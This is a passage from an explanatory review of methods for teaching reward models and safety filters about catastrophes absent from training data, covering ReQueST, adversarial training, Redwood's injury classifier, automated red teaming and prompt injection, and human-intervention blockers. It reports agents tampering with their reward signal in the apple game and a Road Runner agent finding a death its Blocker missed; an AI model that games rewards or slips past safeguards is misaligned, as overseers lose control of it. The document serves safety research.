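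In another version of the game, the agent could interfere with its own reward. The distance between two red blocks transmitted the reward signal, and the standard agent learned to push the blocks apart instead of collecting apples. ReQueST's agent took its scores from the learned reward model, which penalized approaching the blocks, and was the only agent that could do the task.

The quality of the world model limited these results. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long simulations sometimes became a jumble of colors. Rahtz and colleagues therefore couldn't establish that an agent was safe by running it in the simulator. They chose the reward model's training settings by checking how well the resulting agents performed in the actual game, and they acknowledged that this wouldn't be possible in the real world. The number of unsafe events in training doesn't include this trial and error.

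### Avoiding a fall that no recording showed

The world model's training data included falls because some of the explorers had slipped. Rahtz and colleagues therefore ran a control experiment, which is the most direct test of whether a reward model can recognize a catastrophe missing from its training. They deleted every recording that contained an unsafe state and trained a new world model on the rest. They generated new clips, collected new curves and trained new reward models. The resulting agents were about as safe as before, both at the cliff and around the blocks.

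The instructions for drawing the curves probably explain why. People gave the lowest score to being near the edge as well as to falling, and the safe recordings included many views from near the edge. The reward model could learn to penalize those views without an example of a fall, and an agent that stays away from the edge doesn't fall. For the delivery robot, a clip that ends a meter from the open elevator shaft could be enough if the person labeling it knows what would happen next.

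This is good evidence that a reward model can learn about an unvisited danger from imagined examples. It doesn't extend to a danger that nobody has thought of. The instructions named the edge and the blocks as hazards, so the experiment didn't test whether the people drawing the curves would have noticed an unexpected one.

### The porcelain cup

Rahtz and colleagues say their method requires that people first be able to explore safely and thoroughly. This was practical in a small arena, where twenty people could share the work. But few people can fly a helicopter safely, and ordinary flights reveal little about how it behaves in aerobatics.

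The method also relies to some extent on near-unsafe states, which look dangerous before any harm has occurred. The paper's counterexample is a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe while the gripper is closed and can't be saved once it opens. There is no intermediate state, like standing near a cliff, that people could label as a warning.

They suggested two ways around this. The robot could practice by dropping plastic cups, in the hope that the world model will generalize to porcelain. But a plastic cup would fall the same way without shattering, so the reward model would still need a person's label or some other source of knowledge to treat porcelain differently. Alternatively, high scores for carrying the cup properly might keep the robot from ever opening its gripper. This is less reliable when the danger lies on the way to the goal. In the game with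 the red blocks, the agent had to pass the blocks to reach the apples, so the reward model had to penalize the blocks as well as reward progress.

Finally, people must recognize the unsafe state or a wider set of states around it. Rahtz and colleagues thought this was a reasonable assumption for present tasks but perhaps not for future AI systems, which might tamper in ways people can't detect. The method would already fail on the toxic vapor from the delivery robot's wheels, because nobody could see it in a simulation.

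### How large must the penalty be?

A reward model that recognizes the broken cup can still fail if the penalty is too small or comes too late to affect the agent's choice. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) calculated how large the penalty must be. They call a state irrecoverable if nothing bad has happened yet but every possible sequence of actions leads to failure. A car traveling too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian is in an irrecoverable state.

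The calculation assumes that actions have predictable effects and that failure follows within H steps of entering an irrecoverable state. Each step's reward lies between r_min and r_max. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is slightly less than 1. After a failure, the agent receives −C at every step forever.

Consider the best case for an unsafe action. The agent collects the maximum reward for H steps and then pays the penalty, for a total of

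[r_max × (1 − γᴴ) − C × γᴴ] / (1 − γ)

In the worst case for a safe action, the agent receives the minimum reward forever, which totals r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action always wins if its worst case is better than the unsafe action's best case. Solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99. An agent that will fail in ten steps can first collect rewards with a discounted total of up to 9.6. The penalty comes ten steps later and is multiplied by 0.904, so it must be at least 10.6 to offset those rewards. The table gives the required penalty for other delays, applied once when the failure occurs.

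| Steps until failure | Value of one point at that time | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 173 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | about 15,100 |

When harm quickly follows an action, a modest penalty is enough to prevent the action. A cup dropped from a height of one meter hits the floor in less than half a second, or about nine steps for a robot that acts 20 times a second. A penalty of roughly ten times the best reward for a single step would stop the robot from letting go. The hard part is predicting that the cup will break and recognizing that as bad. A slow disaster, such as a chemical leak that becomes unstoppable hours before anyone is hurt, requires a huge penalty and a world model that stays accurate all the way to the harm. Marking the near-unsafe states, as the people who watched the apple game did, shortens the delay, so the penalty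 can be smaller and the world model doesn't have to stay accurate for as long.

The formula gives a minimum penalty, and designers could choose a far larger one. In tests with simulated running and hopping robots, Thomas and colleagues found that a larger penalty reduced accidents but slowed learning. Rahtz and colleagues had a similar problem with their standard agent, which learned with a penalty of 1 point for a fall but not with 5 or 10.

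The calculation is also less useful when actions have random effects. Thomas and colleagues outlined an extension in which an action counts as safe if the risk of ever failing after it, assuming the best possible behavior from then on, is below a threshold p. After an unsafe action, the chance of failure within H steps is at least q. With rewards between 0 and 1, their formula yields a valid penalty only if q × γᴴ is greater than p, but they point out that q can't exceed p, so the formula never yields one. This is because an action just above the threshold is hardly riskier than one just below it. A penalty lowers the value of both almost equally, so a small difference in ordinary rewards can determine which one is chosen.

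Their method assumes that an engineer has already specified which states count as failures. ReQueST could supply that specification, since its reward model learns from people which states are unsafe. The combination would still require a world model that can predict the failure at least H steps ahead.

### What newer video models have added

World models can now generate realistic video of robots and traffic, and several research groups have used them to generate video of failures. In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) took a robot's motion from a recorded failure, such as dropping a reel of electronic parts, and transferred it to a scene in which the robot had succeeded. The world model then generated a video of what would have happened. The researchers trained a failure detector on 75 of these clips and 66 real recordings.

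In a separate set of real recordings with 36 failures, the detector caught 33, while the best detector trained only on real recordings caught 28. False alarms also fell, from 5 in 41 clean runs to none. But all the failures were missed pickups, slips or drops during a handover, and the real training data contained examples of each. The generated clips helped the detector recognize familiar failures in new surroundings, but it wasn't tested on a new kind of failure.

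Artificial failures are less useful if they don't resemble real ones. Tian and colleagues tested three robot reward models. One of them, ReWind, had learned from recordings of successes and from artificial failures that its developers made by altering those recordings. All three models agreed with people about how to rank 72 to 77 percent of pairs of robot runs in simple pick-and-place tasks, but only 52 to 62 percent in tool use, where guessing would give 50 percent. Tian and colleagues argue that altered successes don't show how a robot gets into trouble while reacting to its own mistakes. Showing another of the models real failure videos improved its accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks. The researchers want to use world models to generate more varied failures to supplement real ones.

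The recent method most similar to ReQueST's search is *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026). A video world model starts from random noise, and different noise produces a different future for the same actions. *StressDream* adjusts the noise until the video shows an outcome described in words, such as coffee beans spilling. Its objective, like ReQueST's, has two parts. The first is a score for how well the clip matches the description, given by a vision-language model, which can answer questions about video. The second keeps the noise statistically ordinary so that the clip stays plausible.

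In tests on robot manipulation, this raised the share of failures that the simulations revealed from 54 to 94 percent. Seo and colleagues then retrained a robot's policy on successful demonstrations, giving a tenth of the usual weight to those that failed in the steered simulations. The policy's success rate rose from 39 to 71 percent. The method can therefore identify a risky action even if the recorded attempt succeeded. But a person has to describe the failure first, whereas ReQueST's four searches work without a description and a person judges the results.

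In one experiment, researchers tried to steer two versions of a learned driving simulator toward collisions. Only one version had trained on videos of collisions. The other couldn't produce a collision even with steering, and it did worse than random samples from the first. A person searching that simulator would never have found a crash to label.

World models can also show an action succeeding when it would really fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reduced this error by training on failures they had first carried out in a physics simulator or on a real robot arm. The improvement carried over unevenly to other objects and kinds of failure. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports more encouraging results for new combinations of actions. Its world model generated failed attempts when given faulty actions, and plausible videos for action sequences that weren't in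 its final training data. But these examples involve ordinary manipulation errors, and the model had already learned from a large collection of simulated robot tasks.

Much like ReQueST, *DreamTrue* (2026) trains a reward model on human labels of generated robot video, but it uses the reward model to improve the video generator. The labels mark visual and physical defects, so the reward model can penalize a video of a cup passing through a table, but it isn't trained to penalize a realistic video of a cup smashing on the floor.

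These studies go beyond the apple game in realism and in their use of physical robots, but they don't extend its main result to new kinds of danger. The driving experiment is consistent with the control experiment at the cliff, where agents stayed safe although no recording showed a fall. The driving model had to generate the crash itself, while the apple game's world model only had to show the edge from nearby. A driving model without collisions in its data could still generate a car following another too closely, and a person could label that as dangerous. For the porcelain cup, the simulator would have to show the cup breaking.

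## Can a deliberate search find failures that nobody listed?

A deliberate search can find failures that nobody listed, but so far it has mostly found new routes to harms that people had already described. ReQueST looks for imagined behavior worth labeling, including behavior with low predicted rewards. In *Learning with Catastrophes*, Christiano proposed searching for situations in which the agent itself would cause a catastrophe, and continuing until none are left.

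### Searching every possible world

The proposal depends on an oracle, such as a quality analyst, who can read any transcript and decide whether it is catastrophic. A transcript records what the agent observed and did in one episode, such as a single delivery. Because the oracle can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, training can begin before the agent has acted in the world. The agent can't consult the oracle once it is at work, because nobody has time to review each action. The mentor in Plaut and colleagues' theory is available while the agent works, but gives advice only about situations that actually arise.

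If the oracle can answer any number of questions, the following loop runs before every real episode.

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and record the transcripts.
2. If the oracle finds a catastrophic transcript, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.

Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a catastrophe scores worse than any real episode. For the delivery robot, the possible environments include an office with open elevator doors. The search covers all of these environments, so nobody has to think of the open doors in advance.

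The loop must end if the agent is a competent learner. Christiano assumes that at least one policy never causes a catastrophe, and a competent learner needs only a limited number of lessons to match the best such policy. Each catastrophic transcript is one lesson, so the number of corrections is at most the time the agent needs to learn that policy plus the number of real episodes.

Step 1 can take far too long. If a delivery takes 20 steps and the robot's sensor can return ten different readings at each step, there are 10^20 possible sequences of readings. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 3,200 years. Each additional step multiplies the time by ten, and a camera can return far more than ten different images.

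### A game against an adversary

Christiano's practical version, a form of adversarial training, replaces the exhaustive search with a second learner, the adversary, which plays the part of the environment. The adversary chooses what the agent observes, the agent acts, and they alternate until the episode ends. If the oracle judges the transcript catastrophic, the agent receives −1 and the adversary +1. Otherwise the adversary receives −1. The agent moves on to a real episode only after completing a set number of these games in a row without a catastrophe.

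Surviving the games is much weaker evidence than passing an exhaustive search. An agent that loses 1 percent of games still has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 in a row. The games also reveal nothing about dangers that the adversary never creates. An adversary that has learned to win by putting boxes in the robot's way may never open an elevator door. Christiano hoped for an adversary so good that the real world couldn't produce a catastrophe it had missed, but he saw serious problems with the approach and didn't expect it to work on its own.

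The game trains the agent directly, but the oracle's verdicts could also train a reward model. In a comment under the post, avturchin suggested a separate network to predict the verdicts when there is no time to ask the oracle. The agent would choose among the plans that this network accepts, preferring those that remain acceptable after small changes. That would rule out a plan in which a car skids between two pedestrians, even if the network predicted that it would miss them both.

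### Is any policy always safe?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned the assumption that some policy is safe whatever the environment does. If the oracle evaluates only outcomes, then for any outcome it would label catastrophic, some possible environment produces that outcome regardless of the agent's actions. For example, a ceiling could collapse, and no amount of training would teach the delivery robot to prevent it.

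Another commenter, rmoehn, replied that Christiano's oracle takes actions as well as observations as input, and flags bad decisions rather than bad luck. Shah answered that the training would then prevent only catastrophes that someone could have foreseen, and that the post should have stated that the oracle must be able to identify them. rmoehn agreed, having already pointed out that an agent held responsible for every catastrophe would put much of its effort into guarding against them and neglect its main task.

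Judging decisions is a reasonable way to make the problem solvable, but it excludes unforeseen dangers almost by definition. When the delivery robot rolled onto the new floor sealant, nobody would have called its decision bad. Even if the search had found the transcript, an oracle applying Christiano's standard would have accepted it.

### Injuries in made-up stories

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, tried adversarial training on a task where failures did no real harm. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues used a language model that read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, which was not supposed to introduce any injury to a character. They trained a classifier to score each new sentence for injury and discarded those that scored too high. The classifier was in effect a reward model for one kind of disaster,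 and any injury it missed counted as a catastrophe.

The researchers began with a classifier trained on 166,210 labeled passages, mostly from fan fiction, and attacked it in three rounds. First, contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but got a low score from the classifier. A language model then paraphrased the successful passages. Finally, contractors rewrote existing passages with a tool that suggested changes likely to lower the score. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on data that included the failures found so far. They kept the total number of training passages the same, so any improvement came from better examples rather than more of them.

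People had to confirm that each passage contained an injury. Ziegler explained in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that if another model could tell reliably, the team should have used that model as the classifier.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
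| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless ordinary passages rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

After the training, contractors took about twice as long to find a failure, but at 26 minutes each, one contractor could still find about 18 in an eight-hour day. On ordinary passages, the training made no measurable difference. Each classifier missed two or three injuries, too few to tell which is best. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* is about estimating the probability of such rare failures.

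The classifiers missed so few injuries largely because the researchers set a very strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. People still rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones, because the language model could write another sentence after a rejection. Ziegler expected a strict threshold to hurt performance more in tasks that leave less freedom. For example, a delivery robot with only one corridor to its destination can't keep proposing new routes until one is accepted.

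### Kinds of injury that nobody tried

Some evidence suggests that the training carried over from one kind of attack to another. Each round made the classifier harder to fool with the rewriting tool, even before its training data included passages made with it. Passages that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, which suggests that the training removed weaknesses without creating many new ones.

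However, Ziegler told Filan that the contractors relied on a handful of strategies and that others would almost certainly work too. The failures the contractors found in the later classifiers tended to be borderline cases, such as a hint that a character's father had died earlier. When the researchers used the tool themselves and tried different strategies, they got more blatant injuries past the classifier.

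The stories were also less varied than the team had intended. Because of a sorting mistake, most of the stories used to train the generator were about Alex Rider, a fictional teenage spy. Filan wondered how the classifier would treat a character in an *Alice in Wonderland* story who turns into a mushroom, and Ziegler agreed that the test might cover only particular kinds of injury. A kind of injury that accounts for one in 10,000 would have had a 78 percent chance of not appearing among the 2,447 injuries in the test.

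A direct test would leave one kind of injury, such as poisoning, out of both the training data and the attacks, then count how many poisonings the classifier missed. The Redwood experiment didn't include such a test. It shows that adversarial training can make known kinds of failure harder to find, but gives only indirect evidence about unknown kinds.

Ziegler also regretted defining injury so broadly, because much of the effort in training and attacking the classifier went to ambiguous cases. He would have preferred to define the catastrophe narrowly and train the classifier to reject a wider set of passages around it. People did something similar in the apple game when they marked the area near the cliff as unsafe.

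### Adversaries that look for variety

Language models can now do the contractors' job, a practice called automated red teaming. But an adversary rewarded only for winning, as in Christiano's game, earns little extra reward for finding a second kind of failure while the first still works. To measure this effect, Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker and a defender together in three separate runs. Another model estimated how varied the attacks were by the average difference in meaning between those that pursued the same harmful request.

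By the end, the attackers had kept only 61 to 63 percent of their original variety, while their success rate against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two runs, variety first increased, once by as much as 66 percent, so a shorter experiment could have suggested the opposite. Tava points out that an attacker that repeats itself gives the defender a narrower range of failures to learn from. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) also found that successful attacks from an untrained model were slightly more varied than those from the best models trained with reinforcement learning.

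One way to make a search cover more kinds of attack is to sort attacks into a grid, for example by style and type of harm, and keep the most effective attack in each cell. But someone has to choose the categories, so the grid has no cell for a harm that nobody thought of. Safety classifiers trained on data generated from written rules depend on those rules in much the same way. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups attacks by the similarity of their text instead of using a grid. This removes the need to list categories in advance, but two attacks with very different wording can still exploit the same weakness.

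Searching for variety helps. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) required its search to produce varied attacks across many categories, and found more failures, in more categories, than manual testing or fixed templates did. *Active Attacks* (2025) cautions that such methods can still concentrate on easily found failures, and recommends changing the attacker's environment during the search to push it toward harder ones.

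OpenAI has played the game on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with about as much computing power as the company had recently used for reinforcement learning on its production models. They focused on prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a message, web page or file to make an AI system act against its user's or developer's wishes. An attack received no reward if a real attacker couldn't have carried it out. Christiano's requirement that the agent's observations be plausible serves the same purpose.

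When the attacker trained against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses produced more variety, and an attack that worked on one didn't always work on another. GPT-Red also found a complex style of attack that was new at the time, and another research group found it independently. Nobody had listed this style of attack, but the designers had chosen the harms in advance. They gave the attacker goals such as stealing simulated private data or deleting files, and automatic checks established whether it had succeeded, so the new attack caused a harm that the checks could already detect.

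Wallace and colleagues used these attacks to train GPT-5.6, then tested it on attacks and situations left out of its training, including all of agentic coding, where a model writes and runs software. It resisted more than 50 percent of the attacks in every test and 89 percent in the best, and some of the recorded failures may be grading errors. Because whole classes of attack were missing from the training, this is better evidence of generalization than Redwood had. But a model that resists 89 percent of attacks still has a 69 percent chance of failing at least once in ten independent attempts. GPT-Red also found more successful attacks than human testers in one comparison, though Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find classes of attack that it missed.

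### Rare scenes on the road

An adversary testing a self-driving car has to produce physical situations. Waymo (2026), which runs a robotaxi service, announced a world model that generates what a car's cameras and laser sensors would record. Its demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded street with floating furniture, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road.

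The model can generate situations that Waymo's cars have never encountered because it builds on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large, varied set of videos. The driving simulator in the last section couldn't produce a collision because it had never trained on one. Waymo's approach suits dangers that are missing from the driving data but appear in those other videos. Engineers control the scenes with written prompts, changes to the road layout or different driving actions. Someone still has to think of unusual situations, such as meeting an elephant, unless a search program chooses the prompts.

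Generating a scene also doesn't guarantee that the car will respond well to it. On April 20, 2026, about two months after the announcement, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away and that nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim measure, it restricted where and when they could drive when flooding was more likely on faster roads.

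It is unclear whether Waymo had tested the software on generated floods, so the accident doesn't show that such tests fail. But the car detected the water and still took the wrong action.

### What the adversary can create and the judge can recognize

An adversarial search can find a catastrophe only if the adversary can generate the situation and the judge recognizes the catastrophe when it appears. The open elevator shaft meets both conditions, as long as the simulator allows holes in the floor. Mixing bleach with ammonia may meet only the first, because an adversary built from a language model could suggest it, but a judge who sees only two clear liquids going into a bucket might approve. The vapor from the floor sealant meets neither condition, since an ordinary robot simulator doesn't model chemical reactions and the vapor is invisible.

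In *Learning with Catastrophes*, Christiano expected human judges to be enough only for weak AI systems, because a powerful one might do something catastrophic that looked harmless to a person. He proposed that people and AI systems judge together, as a team more capable than the system in training. Such a team might identify the vapor from a list of the chemicals in the sealant and the wheels. The adversary would also need better knowledge, because a simulator that can't represent the reaction won't produce it, no matter how many games the robot plays.

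## What can near misses and human caution teach about disasters?

Near misses and human caution can teach a reward model about a disaster that never happened, as long as somebody saw the danger and reacted. The adversaries in the last section had to stage a catastrophe before a judge could label it, but everyday work also produces evidence. Suppose an employee sees the delivery robot turn toward the open elevator shaft and grabs its handle. A colleague pushing a cart past the same doors slows down and keeps to the opposite wall. Nobody falls, but the recordings contain a blocked action, a drop in speed and an unusually wide detour.

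### Blocking the action

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) turned blocked actions into training data. A person watched an agent learn an Atari game, which ran slowly enough for them to react. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action, and the agent received a penalty instead of its usual reward. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then took over for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

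The Blocker is a safety filter that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to failure. It also works as a simple reward model, because the result of this check triggers the penalty.

Nothing in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so the researchers chose one outcome to forbid in each of three games. They chose outcomes that a last-moment correction could prevent, so the person watching didn't need to play well.

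| Game | Forbidden outcome | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it hadn't trained with, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the death rate fell by a factor of 50, but at that rate ten million frames of play still contain about 1,000 deaths.

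Saunders and colleagues also tried the penalty without the blocking. Those agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but never stopped causing them completely. In Pong, this was because an agent that avoided the forbidden zone stopped collecting examples of it, and further training gradually overwrote what it had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The catastrophic actions stopped only when the researchers froze the agent's learning and made it always take its preferred action. A correct penalty therefore doesn't guarantee safe behavior while the agent is still learning, so the blocking has to continue.

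*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) reports that its agents kept steering around a danger zone after the researchers had switched off all interventions. This doesn't establish that they learned a more durable lesson than the Pong agent, because the test used policies that had finished training, and the Pong agent was also safe when its policy was frozen.

### A death that the Blocker missed

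In Road Runner, the agent controls a bird that a coyote is chasing. If the bird dies at the right moment, the agent can replay part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. The agent could therefore raise its score by finding any kind of death that the Blocker failed to block.

An early version of the Blocker worked well at first, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker probably failed to catch this because the corner looked unlike the agent's usual positions. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labeled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate to a twentieth of what it had been.

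Careless labeling was therefore part of the problem. The rest is harder to fix, because an agent that maximizes its score also searches for gaps in its safeguards. The Blocker missed the coyote, a familiar danger, in an unfamiliar place.

### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimated how long a person has to watch:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophic attempt × attempts needed

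Training the Blocker takes longer when the agent is already safer, because the agent attempts fewer catastrophes for it to learn from. In Pong, the Blocker needed 120 examples of attempted catastrophes. The agent was a beginner and attempted one in every 166 observations, so at 0.8 seconds per observation, the person had to watch for about four and a half hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid the catastrophic zone would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of nonstop watching.

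The estimate for Montezuma's Revenge, which has ledges in many rooms, was at least a year, because an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room. Saunders and colleagues suggested using agents that seek out catastrophes early, while a person is still watching. They also suggested calling the person back only when the agent approaches an unfamiliar area, much as the agents that consult a mentor do.

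*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) describes a method that gets more training data from each intervention. The person sees the agent's predicted path and can take over before anything goes wrong. The program then records the person's action as better than the agent's, both in the current state and in each of the next few predicted states. With four predicted states, one intervention yields five comparisons, four of them about situations the agent hasn't reached. This helps if the same correction suits all five states. Braking is right at both one meter and half a meter from a shaft, but a swerve that avoids one obstacle could be the wrong move a second later.

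Interventions also reveal little about what the agent should do instead. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated lunar lander with a supervisor that stopped it for descending too fast near the ground. An agent that learned only to avoid being stopped stayed away from the ground and never landed. Unless the interventions are very informative, many policies avoid them equally well. The researchers' method also penalizes departures from an earlier policy that already has some knowledge of the task, and an agent trained this way learned to land. The method also worked when interventions were late or mistaken, though all the supervisors were programs rather than people.

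### What carefulness reveals

A blocked action shows that an outcome is unacceptable but not how bad it is. Demonstrations have the same weakness. Suppose an expert steers the robot around a puddle and later around the open shaft, and each detour reduces the reward by 2 points. A penalty of 3 points or 3,000 points would explain either detour.

Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, proposed using human caution as another clue. People take more care when a catastrophe is possible, and an observer can learn from this without seeing the catastrophe. For example, young animals can learn to fear a predator by watching a parent react to it.

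In the experiment, an expert moves around a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one side. Moves can go astray, but the expert can reduce the risk by choosing a higher level of care, c. A move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−c), and carries a penalty that rises in proportion to c.

A simplified version shows how this separates the puddle from the shaft. Suppose the robot has to pass the hazard in a single step, and a failed move always ends in it. Each level of care costs 1 point, and the hazard costs D points. The expected cost is then

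c + D × 2^(−c)

| Level of care | Cost beside a puddle (D = 10) | Cost beside a shaft (D = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 501.0 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 128.0 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 36.3 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| 11 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

A sensible expert chooses level 3 beside the puddle and level 9 beside the shaft. An observer who knows the costs of care can estimate the harm of an accident, D, from these choices. Each extra level halves the remaining risk, so level c is the best choice only if D lies between 2^c and 2^(c+1). Level 3 implies a harm of 8 to 16 points, and level 9 implies 512 to 1,024. Even if the robot passes safely both times, the recordings show that an accident at the shaft would have been far worse than one at the puddle.

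In the grid experiment, Hanslope and Aitchison recovered the severity of the fall from 100 computer-generated runs with 14 levels of care. A standard method that ignored care used 10,000 runs and located the cliff and the goal, but it greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. In theory, that method finds the right reward with unlimited data, but an expert who rarely makes mistakes provides very few falls to learn from. One of the researchers also played the game ten times, holding down a key for longer to move more carefully. The rewards inferred from these games varied considerably but still showed that the fall was severe.

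This is a promising way to estimate the size of a penalty, which comparisons handle badly, but the evidence comes from a toy setting. The player stated the level of care directly, whereas a real robot would have to infer it, perhaps from a person's speed, and people also slow down because they are tired or carrying something heavy. A scale with a maximum also can't separate harms that exceed it. If care stops at level 14 in the simplified example, an expert will choose that level for any harm above about 16,000 points, so a broken leg and an explosion could look the same.

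Above all, caution reflects what people believe, so nobody would slow down for the vapor from the floor sealant.

### Keeping a distance

The distance experts keep from a hazard is also informative, but it doesn't show exactly where the hazard begins. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) studied programs that infer safety rules from accident-free demonstrations. They proved that, under ideal conditions, such a program learns the states from which failure is certain, not just the failure itself. A driver who never hits a tree also never gets into a position where hitting it is unavoidable, so the program can't use the demonstrations to tell the two apart.

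The rule is useful for avoiding accidents because it gives a warning before any harm occurs and requires no example of a crash. But the danger zone depends on how the expert's vehicle moves. A car traveling at 10 meters per second stops within 10 meters if it brakes at 5 meters per second squared. On ice, where it might brake at only 1 meter per second squared, it needs 50 meters. If the car is 30 meters from a fallen tree that completely blocks an icy road, a crash is already certain, but a rule learned on dry roads would raise no alarm.

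### Near misses on the road

Road safety researchers have long used near misses because crashes are rare. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Simulating the Unseen* that crash prediction should rely much more on near misses. They cite SHRP2, a large study of everyday driving that recorded hundreds of crashes and thousands of near-crashes. If events are independent, a rate estimated from 100 crashes has a typical error of about 10 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for 5,000 near-crashes.

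The second estimate is more precise, but it measures near-crashes. A common indicator is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if they kept their current speeds and paths. Li and colleagues consider a value close to zero a reliable warning. Values between 1 and 2.5 seconds are ambiguous, and many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely.

Drivers' reactions can help identify the serious cases. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) trains a model to score the risk of a planned path. Its collision label depends on whether two vehicles overlap, so a narrow escape gets the same zero as an uneventful drive. The method therefore adds a second label, based on evasive maneuvers as well as collisions. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) turns crash and near-crash records into rankings instead of assigning a numerical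 risk to every moment. A model then learns from the rankings which situations are riskier than others. This makes better use of scarce data, but a ranking alone doesn't show how much worse a crash would be.

### Learning fear from real failures

Some danger signals require the agent to fail first. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, trained a separate fear model to predict whether a catastrophe was near. After each catastrophe, the program labels the states from the last few steps as dangerous and earlier ones as safe. It keeps the dangerous examples permanently, and they make up half of every batch used to train the fear model. The agent then learns to value an action at

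reward + best value available from the next state − λ × F(next state)

where F is the predicted probability of an imminent catastrophe and λ sets the size of the penalty.

One test was a hill where the reward rises with height until the player falls off the edge. A standard agent learned to avoid the edge but later drifted back over it repeatedly. Agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 games. The number of steps before a failure that count as dangerous also mattered. In a game about balancing a pole on a cart, some agents with a five-step warning kept failing because five steps left no time to recover. Warnings of 20 steps worked better. The Atari results were mixed. In Asteroids the agent scored more points and died less often, while in Seaquest it scored more but died about as often as before.

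A fear model can recognize a new situation that resembles the moments before an earlier accident. It can't prevent the first accident of a given kind, so it is better suited to games and cheap robots than to settings where a single accident could be catastrophic, such as near an elevator shaft.

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to remove the need for that first accident by showing their agent 38 short sequences of an approach to danger and 38 safe ones. The agent had to reach a goal along a simulated sidewalk without stepping into the road. With a medium fear threshold, its games averaged 135 of a possible 150 steps, compared with 115 for an agent without fear, but it almost never reached the goal. Games with an older version that learned from single images lasted only 61 steps, because it applied a small penalty all the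 time and so made ending the game early the best strategy. The experiment shows that a few examples can change an agent's behavior, but it is weak evidence that they can make a useful agent safe.

### Failing in simulation first

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, let the agent fail where failure is cheap, such as in a simulator, and then transferred the lesson to a new task. During the first stage, a network called a safety critic learns to estimate the chance that an action will eventually lead to failure. Its estimate for a state that hasn't failed yet is

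Q(state, action) = γ × expected Q(next state, next action)

and a failed state has a value of 1. As before, γ makes distant failures count for less. In the second stage, the critic rules out any action whose estimate exceeds a chosen threshold. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate.

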